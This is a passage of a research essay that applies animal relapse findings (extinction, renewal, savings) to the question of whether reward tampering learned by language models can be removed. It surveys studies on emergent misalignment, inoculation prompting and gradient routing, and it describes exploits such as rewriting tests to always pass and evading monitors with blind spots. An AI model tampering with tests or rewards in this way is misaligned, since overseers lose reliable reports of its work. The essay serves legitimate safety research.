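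An older experiment on rabbits found that fear-like responses recovered after a gradual reduction in intensity, so the effect may depend on how large each step feels to the animal. There is little evidence in people. *The effect of gradual extinction training* reports an attempt to measure renewal and reacquisition in human volunteers, which failed because the gradual group was still responding at the end of extinction. For rewards, Gershman and colleagues cite one earlier study in which a gradual reduction slowed reacquisition. None of these experiments used this method to wean an animal off a drug, and drugs have effects on the body that tones and shocks lack.

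### Attempts to erase the memory

Some researchers have tried to alter the original memory directly. Retrieving a memory seems to make it temporarily unstable, so the brain has to store it again, a process called *reconsolidation*. Drugs that block protein synthesis can disrupt reconsolidation in animals, but the effect depends on timing. In one experiment, medaka fish that received the drug after a single reminder lost their fear, while fish that received it after several reminders lost the extinction memory and became afraid again. The 2017 model explains this by assuming that the drug damages whichever association the animal currently thinks is relevant. It also predicts that old and strong memories will resist the treatment, as experiments have found. This is a problem for treating addiction, because memories of drug use are usually both old and strong.

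Retrieval-extinction needs no drug. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Retrieval-Extinction Procedures in Preventing Relapse* describes the original experiment by Monfils and co-workers. Rats that feared a tone heard it once as a reminder and then, after a delay, another 18 times without shocks. They behaved like other rats during extinction, but their fear did not return. Schiller and co-workers then reported the same effect in people. *Retrieval-Extinction and Relapse Prevention* adds that Xue and co-workers used the procedure to reduce cocaine and opiate seeking in rodents.

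The effect is strange, because a reminder tone without a shock is one more extinction trial. Gershman and colleagues propose that the learner keeps revising its beliefs during the pause after the reminder. A single missing shock is weak evidence for a new cause, so the learner weakens the old association instead, several times if the pause is long enough. When the main session begins, its prediction errors are smaller, and it keeps correcting the old memory. If the pause is too long, a new cause becomes more plausible. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* reproduces this dependence on pause length with a different model. Simulated fear was lower with a pause of 5 time units than with a pause of 1 or 100.

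The procedure has a poor replication record. *Are fear memories erasable?* reports two human experiments in which fear returned whether or not the volunteers had a reminder. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance* repeated Schiller's human experiment with 66 to 68 participants, enough for an 85% chance of detecting a halving of the fear memory. Fear returned equally to the signals with and without a reminder. The paper notes that the original study, with 18 participants, did not report a direct comparison of the two signals.

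Struik, De Vries and Peters (2019), in *Detrimental Effects of a Retrieval-Extinction Procedure on Nicotine Seeking*, set out to repeat the cocaine result in rats and extend it to nicotine, and found that the procedure made nicotine seeking worse.

Defenders of retrieval-extinction can point to details that might explain its failures. In *Reminder duration determines threat memory modification in humans*, short reminders prevented fear from returning and long ones did not, as the latent-cause model would predict. But even a real benefit need not mean that the memory was erased. *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* tested rats a little over three hours after the procedure and found them as afraid as if they had had no extinction. *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear* concludes that the data look more like improved extinction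 than a rewritten memory, and calls it debatable whether the effect is reproducible across tasks. Retrieval-extinction is at best an unreliable treatment, and gradual extinction has a more consistent record so far, though from fewer experiments.

### Relapse after treatment and recovery without it

The old memory survives almost everything in these experiments, but this does not necessarily make addiction permanent. Philosophy News' *Reconciling and Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction* summarises the epidemiology as showing that most diagnosable cases of substance abuse and dependence resolve before middle age. However, *Dopamine system as a mediator between psychological symptoms and relapse tendency* cites annual relapse rates as high as 40–60% after treatment.

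The two findings are compatible. If each attempt to stop has only a 30% chance of lasting, and attempts are independent, 83% of people will have stopped for good after five attempts. Researchers will therefore see mostly relapse if they follow single attempts and mostly recovery if they follow people over their whole lives.

Critics use the recovery figures against the view that addiction is a chronic brain disease. Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy, in *Alternative Models of Addiction*, describe this as the view that drug use changes the brain in ways that leave the user with no choice or control. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues that literal compulsion would rule out natural recovery (recovery without treatment), which is common and often follows a reduction in stress or the discovery of another source of meaning. This is a good argument against literal compulsion, but it has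 less force against the weaker claim that some people remain vulnerable for life, because a person can stop using a drug and still be at risk.

Defenders of the disease model can reply that general surveys and clinics cover different people. Patients in treatment tend to have more severe problems, more psychiatric illness and fewer alternatives, so mild cases that resolve early are weak evidence about them. Clinics also see a disproportionate share of long cases, because people who stay dependent for longer have more time to enter treatment. Suppose that 100 people become dependent every year, of whom 80 recover after 2 years and 20 after 20 years. At any moment there are 160 short cases and 400 long ones. If a clinic drew evenly on current cases, 71% of its patients would have the long form, although 80% of people who become dependent recover quickly. The reply is sound, but it also means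 that clinical relapse rates cannot describe addiction in general.

Models with separate situations can accommodate both groups. Someone who moves away, changes friends or starts a family may rarely meet the cues that would bring back the old situation. This is one explanation for why most soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam stopped after returning home. Pisupati and colleagues suggest that the less often a person has brought a latent cause to mind, the less likely it is to return. But the models did not predict how many people would recover, so remission data do not yet support one of them over another.

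### The condition for relapse

A learner of this kind relapses when two things are true. It has kept the old mapping from situation to behaviour, and a cue makes it use that mapping in place of the new one. If q is the probability it gives to the old situation, it values the drug at

V = q · V(old) + (1 − q) · V(new)

and relapses when V exceeds the value of the best alternative. With the values from the lever example, 7.3 and 0.1, and an alternative worth 3, this happens when q is above 40%. Going back to the old room, receiving a free dose and waiting a month all raise q. None of them has to teach the learner anything new about the drug.

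The possible treatments change different terms in the equation. Ordinary extinction lowers V(new), which suppresses the response only while q is low. Gradual extinction and erasure are meant to lower V(old). Halving V(old) to 3.65 would raise the threshold for q from 40% to 82%, so even partial success would make relapse much less likely. Providing a better alternative could do more, because if it were worth 8, no cue could cause a return to the drug, even with the old memory intact. This fits Pisupati and colleagues' prediction that strengthening memories and plans unrelated to the drug should help recovery more than trying to erase drug-related ones.

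## Whether learned tampering can be removed from a trained model

Developers who find that a model has learned to tamper can repair the reward channel and train the model further. If the model then stops tampering, the training may have removed the behaviour or only suppressed it, as with a rat at the end of extinction. The relapse tests used on animals can help to tell which.

In the experiments below, no model that learned to tamper was tested in full. The evidence on renewal comes from models that learned reward hacking or wrote insecure code. The evidence on savings comes from models trained on harmful advice or on facts, and that on spontaneous recovery comes only from models trained on facts.

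### Safety training in one context, misbehaviour in another

The most relevant renewal result comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and co-workers, 2025), as described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). MacDiarmid and co-workers trained models in a realistic reinforcement-learning pipeline, where the models learned to hack their rewards and also began to misbehave more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced this broader misbehaviour to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the models as agents. The 70% figure does not measure how often the models hacked their rewards.

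In their own tests, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code without warning the user. The models had learned neither hacking nor tampering, but this fine-tuning produces *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation and asked them eight open-ended questions 100 times each, with and without a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

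In a separate experiment, they mixed the insecure code and the conversations in one dataset. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's answers that were misaligned.

| Training | Ordinary prompt | Coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |

With three models per condition, 0.41% is about 10 of 2,400 answers. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so some renewal occurred, but conversational training had almost eliminated the misbehaviour even under the coding prompt.

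The mixtures left far more behind, probably because the model had to learn which prompts called for insecure code and which called for helpful answers. In the second stage of the sequential training, nothing encouraged it to keep writing insecure code. If developers repaired only some of the environments in a reinforcement-learning run, the training would resemble the mixtures and might teach the model where it can still tamper.

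This doesn't explain why so much misbehaviour survived in MacDiarmid and colleagues' models, which also had their safety training afterwards. The size of the change in context may matter, since a formatting instruction changes a chat question only slightly, whereas a long task with tools has little in common with a chat.

The training data and the measure also affect how complete a treatment looks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a model that had learned to write vulnerable code regained alignment on the main measure after about 35 steps of training on secure code, but took much longer to recover on some other measures. With health data instead, an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" weakened but stayed above its original level. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once. This speed depended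 partly on superficial properties of the data, and after correcting for them, the researchers could again push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

### Why further training tends to suppress

Policy-gradient training changes a model only through the answers the model samples in the contexts developers include. If a model tampers on coding tasks but its safety training consists of chat, it samples no tampering for the training to penalise. The training can then affect the coding behaviour only through weights that both contexts share.

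Suppose the log-odds of misbehaving in a context are the sum of a starting level of −4, a weight shared by all contexts, and a weight specific to that context. Each update changes both weights equally.

| Stage | Shared weight | Coding weight | Chat weight | Misbehaviour in coding | Misbehaviour in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| After reward for tampering in coding | 4 | 4 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
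| After safety training in chat | 1.5 | 4 | −2.5 | 82% | 0.7% |

The model now passes a chat test but still tampers on most coding tasks. The negative chat weight has the same effect as the negative value of box B in the simple learner that showed renewal without inferring a second situation.

Safety training on coding tasks would reduce tampering on those tasks, but its effect weakens as tampering becomes rare. Suppose training stops when the model tampers in one answer in 150, while a model that never learned the exploit would tamper in one in 22,000. A test of 100 tasks would find no tampering by the treated model about half the time. If a later environment reopened the loophole, about 5% of groups of eight answers from the treated model would include tampering, compared with 0.04% for the other model. The treated model would therefore relearn tampering much sooner, an effect known as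 savings.

### Faster relearning at the same starting rate

A treated model can relearn bad behaviour faster even when it misbehaves no more often than an untreated one. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained small open models on harmful advice for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then on good advice until their rate of misaligned answers was within 3 percentage points of its original level. When they trained the models on the harmful advice again, those with longer first exposure became misaligned faster. The same pattern appeared with training on safe responses and on the sentiment of film reviews.

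The treated models also retained a measurable trace of the harmful training. Huang and colleagues calculated the average log-probability that Gemma-2-2B gave to each token of the original harmful advice. Over three runs, it averaged −2.33 before any exposure and −2.14 in models that had trained on the advice for 1,024 steps and then recovered, so the tokens were still about 20% more probable on average than before exposure.

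Their explanation separates how often a model misbehaves from what it does when it misbehaves:

P(answer) = P(bad) · P(answer | bad) + P(good) · P(answer | good)

Further training can return P(bad), the probability of a bad answer, to its old value without restoring P(answer | bad), the probability of each answer given that it is bad. This could matter a lot for tampering. Suppose two models each try to tamper in 1% of their answers. The first has never learned an exploit, and one in ten of its attempts works. The second learned an exploit and was then trained to stop using it, but all of its remaining attempts work. If answers are sampled in groups of eight, about 0.8% of the first model's groups contain a working exploit, compared with 7.7% of the second's. Training would have a working exploit to reinforce about ten times as often in the second model.

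Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples, so they did not test this case. Their design also does not show whether the models retained a harmful disposition or only familiarity with the topic and style of the advice.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, controlled for familiarity in an experiment on invented facts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned one set of facts correctly, saw the names and possible answers for a second set without learning which went together, and learned wrong answers for a third. Zhou then trained it on new facts until it had partly forgotten the old ones. The model relearned the first set faster than the second, but the third set showed no such advantage. Compared with entirely new facts, earlier learning saved a modest 18% or so of the updates. Zhou could erase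 nearly all the difference between the training histories only by damaging the model so badly that it stopped working.

Repeated treatment does not always make relearning faster. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), researchers misaligned and realigned a model five times, in one case using the same dataset for both steps but swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The model's unsafety score after misalignment fell from round to round, and its score after realignment rose, until both settled. Later rounds of misalignment therefore did less harm, though realignment also removed less of it.

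### Recovery during unrelated training

A deployed model's weights do not change with time, so leaving it unused for a month cannot make it tamper again. The closest equivalent to a month's rest for a rat is further training on something else, which a model may well receive before its next release.

Such training can restore facts that a model seemed to have lost. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* by Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), a language model learned two sets of invented biographies, A and B. It then trained only on new biographies whose answers overlapped with those in B. Its recall of A collapsed, partly returned as it learned the new facts, then slowly declined. The model never saw A again, so it must have kept the facts through the collapse.

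A simplified model explains the sequence. Suppose answers from A lie in one half of the vocabulary and the new answers lie in the other. Early in training, every error pushes the model's internal states towards the new half. If an old fact's correct answer had a score of 5 and the best answer in the new half had a score of 2, a push that adds 4 to the new half raises that score to 6, and the model gives the wrong answer. The correct answer still has the highest score in its own half, so the fact has not been erased.

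The network's normalisation then leads training to reverse the push. Normalisation holds the overall size of each internal state fixed, so a large shared push shrinks the differences between facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the push interferes with them, so training removes it and the old answers become readable again. When Palit and colleagues replaced the normalisation in the simplified model, recall of A never returned. When the new answers came from both halves, the model forgot gradually, without the collapse and recovery.

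Something similar could happen if safety training pushed a model towards general caution and later training on difficult tasks removed that push. But tampering may not depend on a shared direction, and the experiment provides no evidence that it does.

Unrelated training can also undo deliberate attempts to erase knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, cite a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which training on subjects such as chemistry restored erased knowledge of business. In their own experiment, they made a model forget the names of ten invented authors, then trained it either on other questions about those authors or on questions about different authors' names. Training on the different names restored the lost ones much more reliably, because those questions had the same sentence structure as the ones whose answers had been erased. Paraphrasing the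 questions before erasing the answers gave better protection against this relearning.

This suggests that whether tampering returns could depend more on the form of later tasks than on their subject. Training on harmless tasks that reuse the old prompt layout, file names and test commands might revive an exploit even if training on unrelated code would not. Yoon and colleagues studied only facts, so this is a hypothesis to test. The rebound Wu and Tang observed during training is not evidence of spontaneous recovery either, because the loophole stayed open and a new way of rewriting the tests began to earn reward.

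### Earlier checkpoints and fresh networks

Developers can discard a model's trained weights and return to a checkpoint saved before it learned to tamper, an option that doesn't exist for patients with addiction. The restored model cannot show savings (faster relearning) from the discarded training, because that training never affected its weights. If developers resume training with the same broken reward channel, the model may learn the exploit again, so they have to repair the channel first.

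Developers also have to restore a checkpoint from before the model learned the exploit. The model may have learned it before reinforcement learning began, from examples it was trained to imitate. In *Countdown-Code*, filtering tampering out of these examples kept it near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Returning only to the start of reinforcement learning would have kept whatever the model had learned from unfiltered examples. Saved records can help developers find the first answer in which the model tampered, but if a monitor misses an earlier exploit, the last safe checkpoint will appear later than it is.

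Retraining a new network with a repaired channel is safer when nobody knows where the tampering began. The closest evidence comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), where two networks learned to imitate a model that had never seen certain unwanted data. One network had previously learned that data, and the other started with random weights. Both came to behave much like the model they imitated. When all three then trained on the unwanted data for 500 steps, the previously exposed network learned it much faster than the other two.

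This result supports retraining from scratch, though the experiment concerned general capabilities, not tampering. Retraining removes the effects of one history of reward, but a new language model would still read about software tests and cheating during pretraining, so it might still find the exploit. The main disadvantage of retraining is the cost of repeating the training, whereas returning to a checkpoint loses only what the model learned afterwards.

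### Inoculation prompting

Context dependence can also help developers. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, or says that it is acceptable, and removes the instruction before release. The model learns to exploit the loophole under that instruction, so training is less likely to make it exploit loopholes in general. The instruction plays the role of box A in the animal experiments, and developers do not return the model to it after training.

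MacDiarmid and co-workers reported that inoculation led to a 75–90% reduction in the broad misbehaviour that followed reward hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated tampering after the developers removed the instruction, but it also hurt performance on the intended task early in training, and performance only partly recovered. Africa and Holmes (2026) note in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6.

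A weakness of inoculation is renewal, the return of a behavior in the context where it was learned. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against a set of answers that together matched Hitler's biography by training them with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, most of the trained models then claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% without inoculation. With the original instruction, they made the claim nearly every time. Some also made it when told never to adopt an unexpected character, apparently because the wording was similar. With a different inoculation prompt, far fewer unexpected prompts triggered the behavior.

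These models learned from fixed examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested the difference by training GPT-4.1 to give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. After training on its own answers, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time under the original instruction, and other prompts no longer triggered them. After training on another model's answers, the rate under the original instruction was 21.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped in a different model. These results may explain why inoculation worked better for MacDiarmid and co-workers, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning.

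Changing what a model believes about reward hacking does not seem to prevent the broader misalignment that follows from it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model still became more broadly misaligned after it learned to hack.

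Africa and Holmes tried to prevent renewal by making the original context impossible to type. They replaced the English instruction with a new token, trained the token to represent the unwanted behaviour, and removed it from the released model's vocabulary. On a task about gaming evaluation metrics, typing the English instruction then had much less effect. But the unwanted behaviour returned when they put the token back, so the method hides the behaviour without deleting it. On two of the three models, an automated search with access to the weights also found other prompts that brought harmful advice back.

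### Confining tampering to parameters that developers can delete

*Gradient routing* controls which parameters learn from each answer. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, call their version GRAFT. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of trainable parameters to each layer, one to keep and one to delete later. The model uses both sets when it writes training answers, and a monitor flags the tampering that it can recognise. The training program then handles each kind of answer differently:

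- **Flagged answers** update only the parameters to be deleted, with twice the usual gradient.
- **Unflagged answers** update both sets.
- **Anchor answers**, which the model writes in a separate environment without loopholes, use and update only the parameters to be kept, so that these learn to work alone.

The monitor does not change the reward, so an answer that evades it scores no better than one it catches. A penalty would reward evasion. The program also leaves flagged answers out of the baseline average. In the earlier example with one tampering answer worth 100, three correct honest answers worth 1 and four wrong ones worth 0, the correct answers would get an advantage of about +0.02 instead of −0.36, which is still small but means that training no longer discourages them.

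Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in the *Countdown-Code* environment. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns both a solution and the function that tests the solution. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number must be used once, or swapping the problem for an easier one. The monitor detects only the first of these exploits.

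| Training | Approximate tampering rate |
|---|---|
| No intervention | most answers |
| Penalty for flagged answers | 26%, nearly all by removing the rule |
| Both parameter sets updated on every answer, one then deleted | 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | near 0% |

On a version of the task with no loopholes, the model solved about 16 percentage points more of the problems after deletion than it had before training. The comparison without routing shows that deleting parameters works only if routing has first put the tampering in them.

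GRAFT also prevented exploits that the monitor could not detect, partly because the model could already pass with the exploit that the monitor recognised. Under GRAFT's formula, an undetected exploit gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only passing answer in a group of eight. That advantage falls to 1.55 if four other answers pass with the recognised exploit. Ward and colleagues suggest that the deletable parameters may also absorb some learning from undetected exploits, but they have little direct evidence for this.

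A larger experiment used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on records of other models working on coding tasks. Half the records contained reward hacking, and the monitor labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt then told the model to cheat, the GRAFT-trained model did not cheat on any of 99 new tasks, while the untrained model cheated on about 30%. The GRAFT-trained model also solved as many tasks as a model trained only on honest records. Without the prompt to cheat, most methods already had low rates of cheating, so GRAFT's advantage was less clear. Each method had only one training run.

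GRAFT's main limitation is that developers have to install the two sets of parameters before the model learns to tamper, so it cannot remove tampering that a model has already learned. If every answer in training involves tampering, there is no honest work to reinforce. Deleting one set of parameters can also remove useful skills, since honest answers update both sets. An undetected exploit can remain in the released model if what the deletable parameters learn from a detected exploit does not carry over to it. The experiments tested only monitors with simple, fixed blind spots, and the reinforcement-learning tasks involved single answers instead of long sessions.

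Africa and Holmes tested GRAFT independently with supervised fine-tuning. The table shows their results for Qwen3.6-27B after training on examples of gaming evaluation metrics. These examples concern reward hacking in general, not tampering with the reward channel.

| Training | Gaming score on new requests, out of 100 | Misaligned answers when a user types the English instruction |
|---|---|---|
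| No remedy | 78.4 | 30.4% |
| English inoculation prompt | 16.9 | 14.7% |
| Removable token | 15.4 | 1.6% |
| GRAFT | 11.4 | 0.1% |

GRAFT had the best scores, though it never trains with the English instruction, so that instruction had little chance of becoming a trigger. It did worse at keeping wanted behaviour. On a task that mixed dangerous sports advice with useful historical background, Gemma-4-31B kept the background in 13% of answers after GRAFT, compared with 89% with the removable token. Developers who remove tampering would therefore have to check what other behaviour they remove with it.

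### A test for removal

The relapse findings suggest a direct test of whether a treatment has removed tampering. Experimenters would start with one checkpoint and train two sets of copies on the same coding tasks. One set would find a loophole, learn to tamper and then receive the treatment. The other would train with the loophole closed throughout. Each set should contain several runs, because Zhou found that two models with the same history could differ by more than the preset margin for equivalence.

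| Test | Procedure | Sign that tampering survived |
|---|---|---|
| Original context | Reopen the loophole in the original tasks, with weights fixed | The treated models tamper more than the never-exposed ones |
| New context | Offer a similar loophole with unfamiliar tools, with weights fixed | The treated models also tamper more here |
| One renewed success | Make one update on a successful tampering answer, then fix the weights | Tampering increases more in the treated models |
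| Delay | Train on unrelated tasks without loopholes, and test at intervals | Tampering returns only in the treated models |
| Relearning | Reward tampering again until half of all answers tamper | The treated models need fewer updates |

The prompts in the first two tests should let the model discover that the loophole is open. Otherwise a reward-seeking model might work honestly because it believes that tampering no longer earns reward. Each test should also use many answers, because experimenters need about 750 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.4% of answers.

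If the treated models tamper more in the original context but not in the new one, the treatment has left a response tied to the old tasks, and developers should include those tasks in the treatment. If the models also tamper more with unfamiliar tools, they have kept a more general tendency, such as looking for loopholes or seeking reward, and blocking the original exploit will not be enough.

The renewed-success test needs a second version in which the experimenters put a working exploit in the model's prompt instead of updating its weights. If only the prompt brings tampering back, the model is responding to information in its context, and removing that information should stop it. If a single update brings tampering back on new tasks, even a rare undetected loophole in later training could restore it.

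In the delay test, only some of the unrelated tasks should share the old tasks' layout and commands. If tampering returns only after those similar tasks, the result would extend Yoon and colleagues' finding from facts to tampering. The model should be tested at intervals because the lost facts in Palit and colleagues' study returned for a while and then faded again, so a single test at the end could miss the recovery.

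To interpret relearning speed, experimenters should compare models that tamper equally often at the start, as Huang and colleagues did. They should also use Zhou's control for familiarity, training another set of copies to read and edit the same test files for legitimate reasons. If these copies learn to tamper as fast as the treated copies relearn it, familiarity with the files explains the faster relearning. If the treated copies are still faster, their history of rewarded tampering has left something more specific than familiarity.

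A treated model that passes the first four tests but relearns tampering quickly may still be suitable for release with fixed weights. It would be a poor starting point for more reinforcement learning, because one missed loophole could bring the tampering back. Developers who plan more training would do better to return to a checkpoint from before the tampering and repair the channel.
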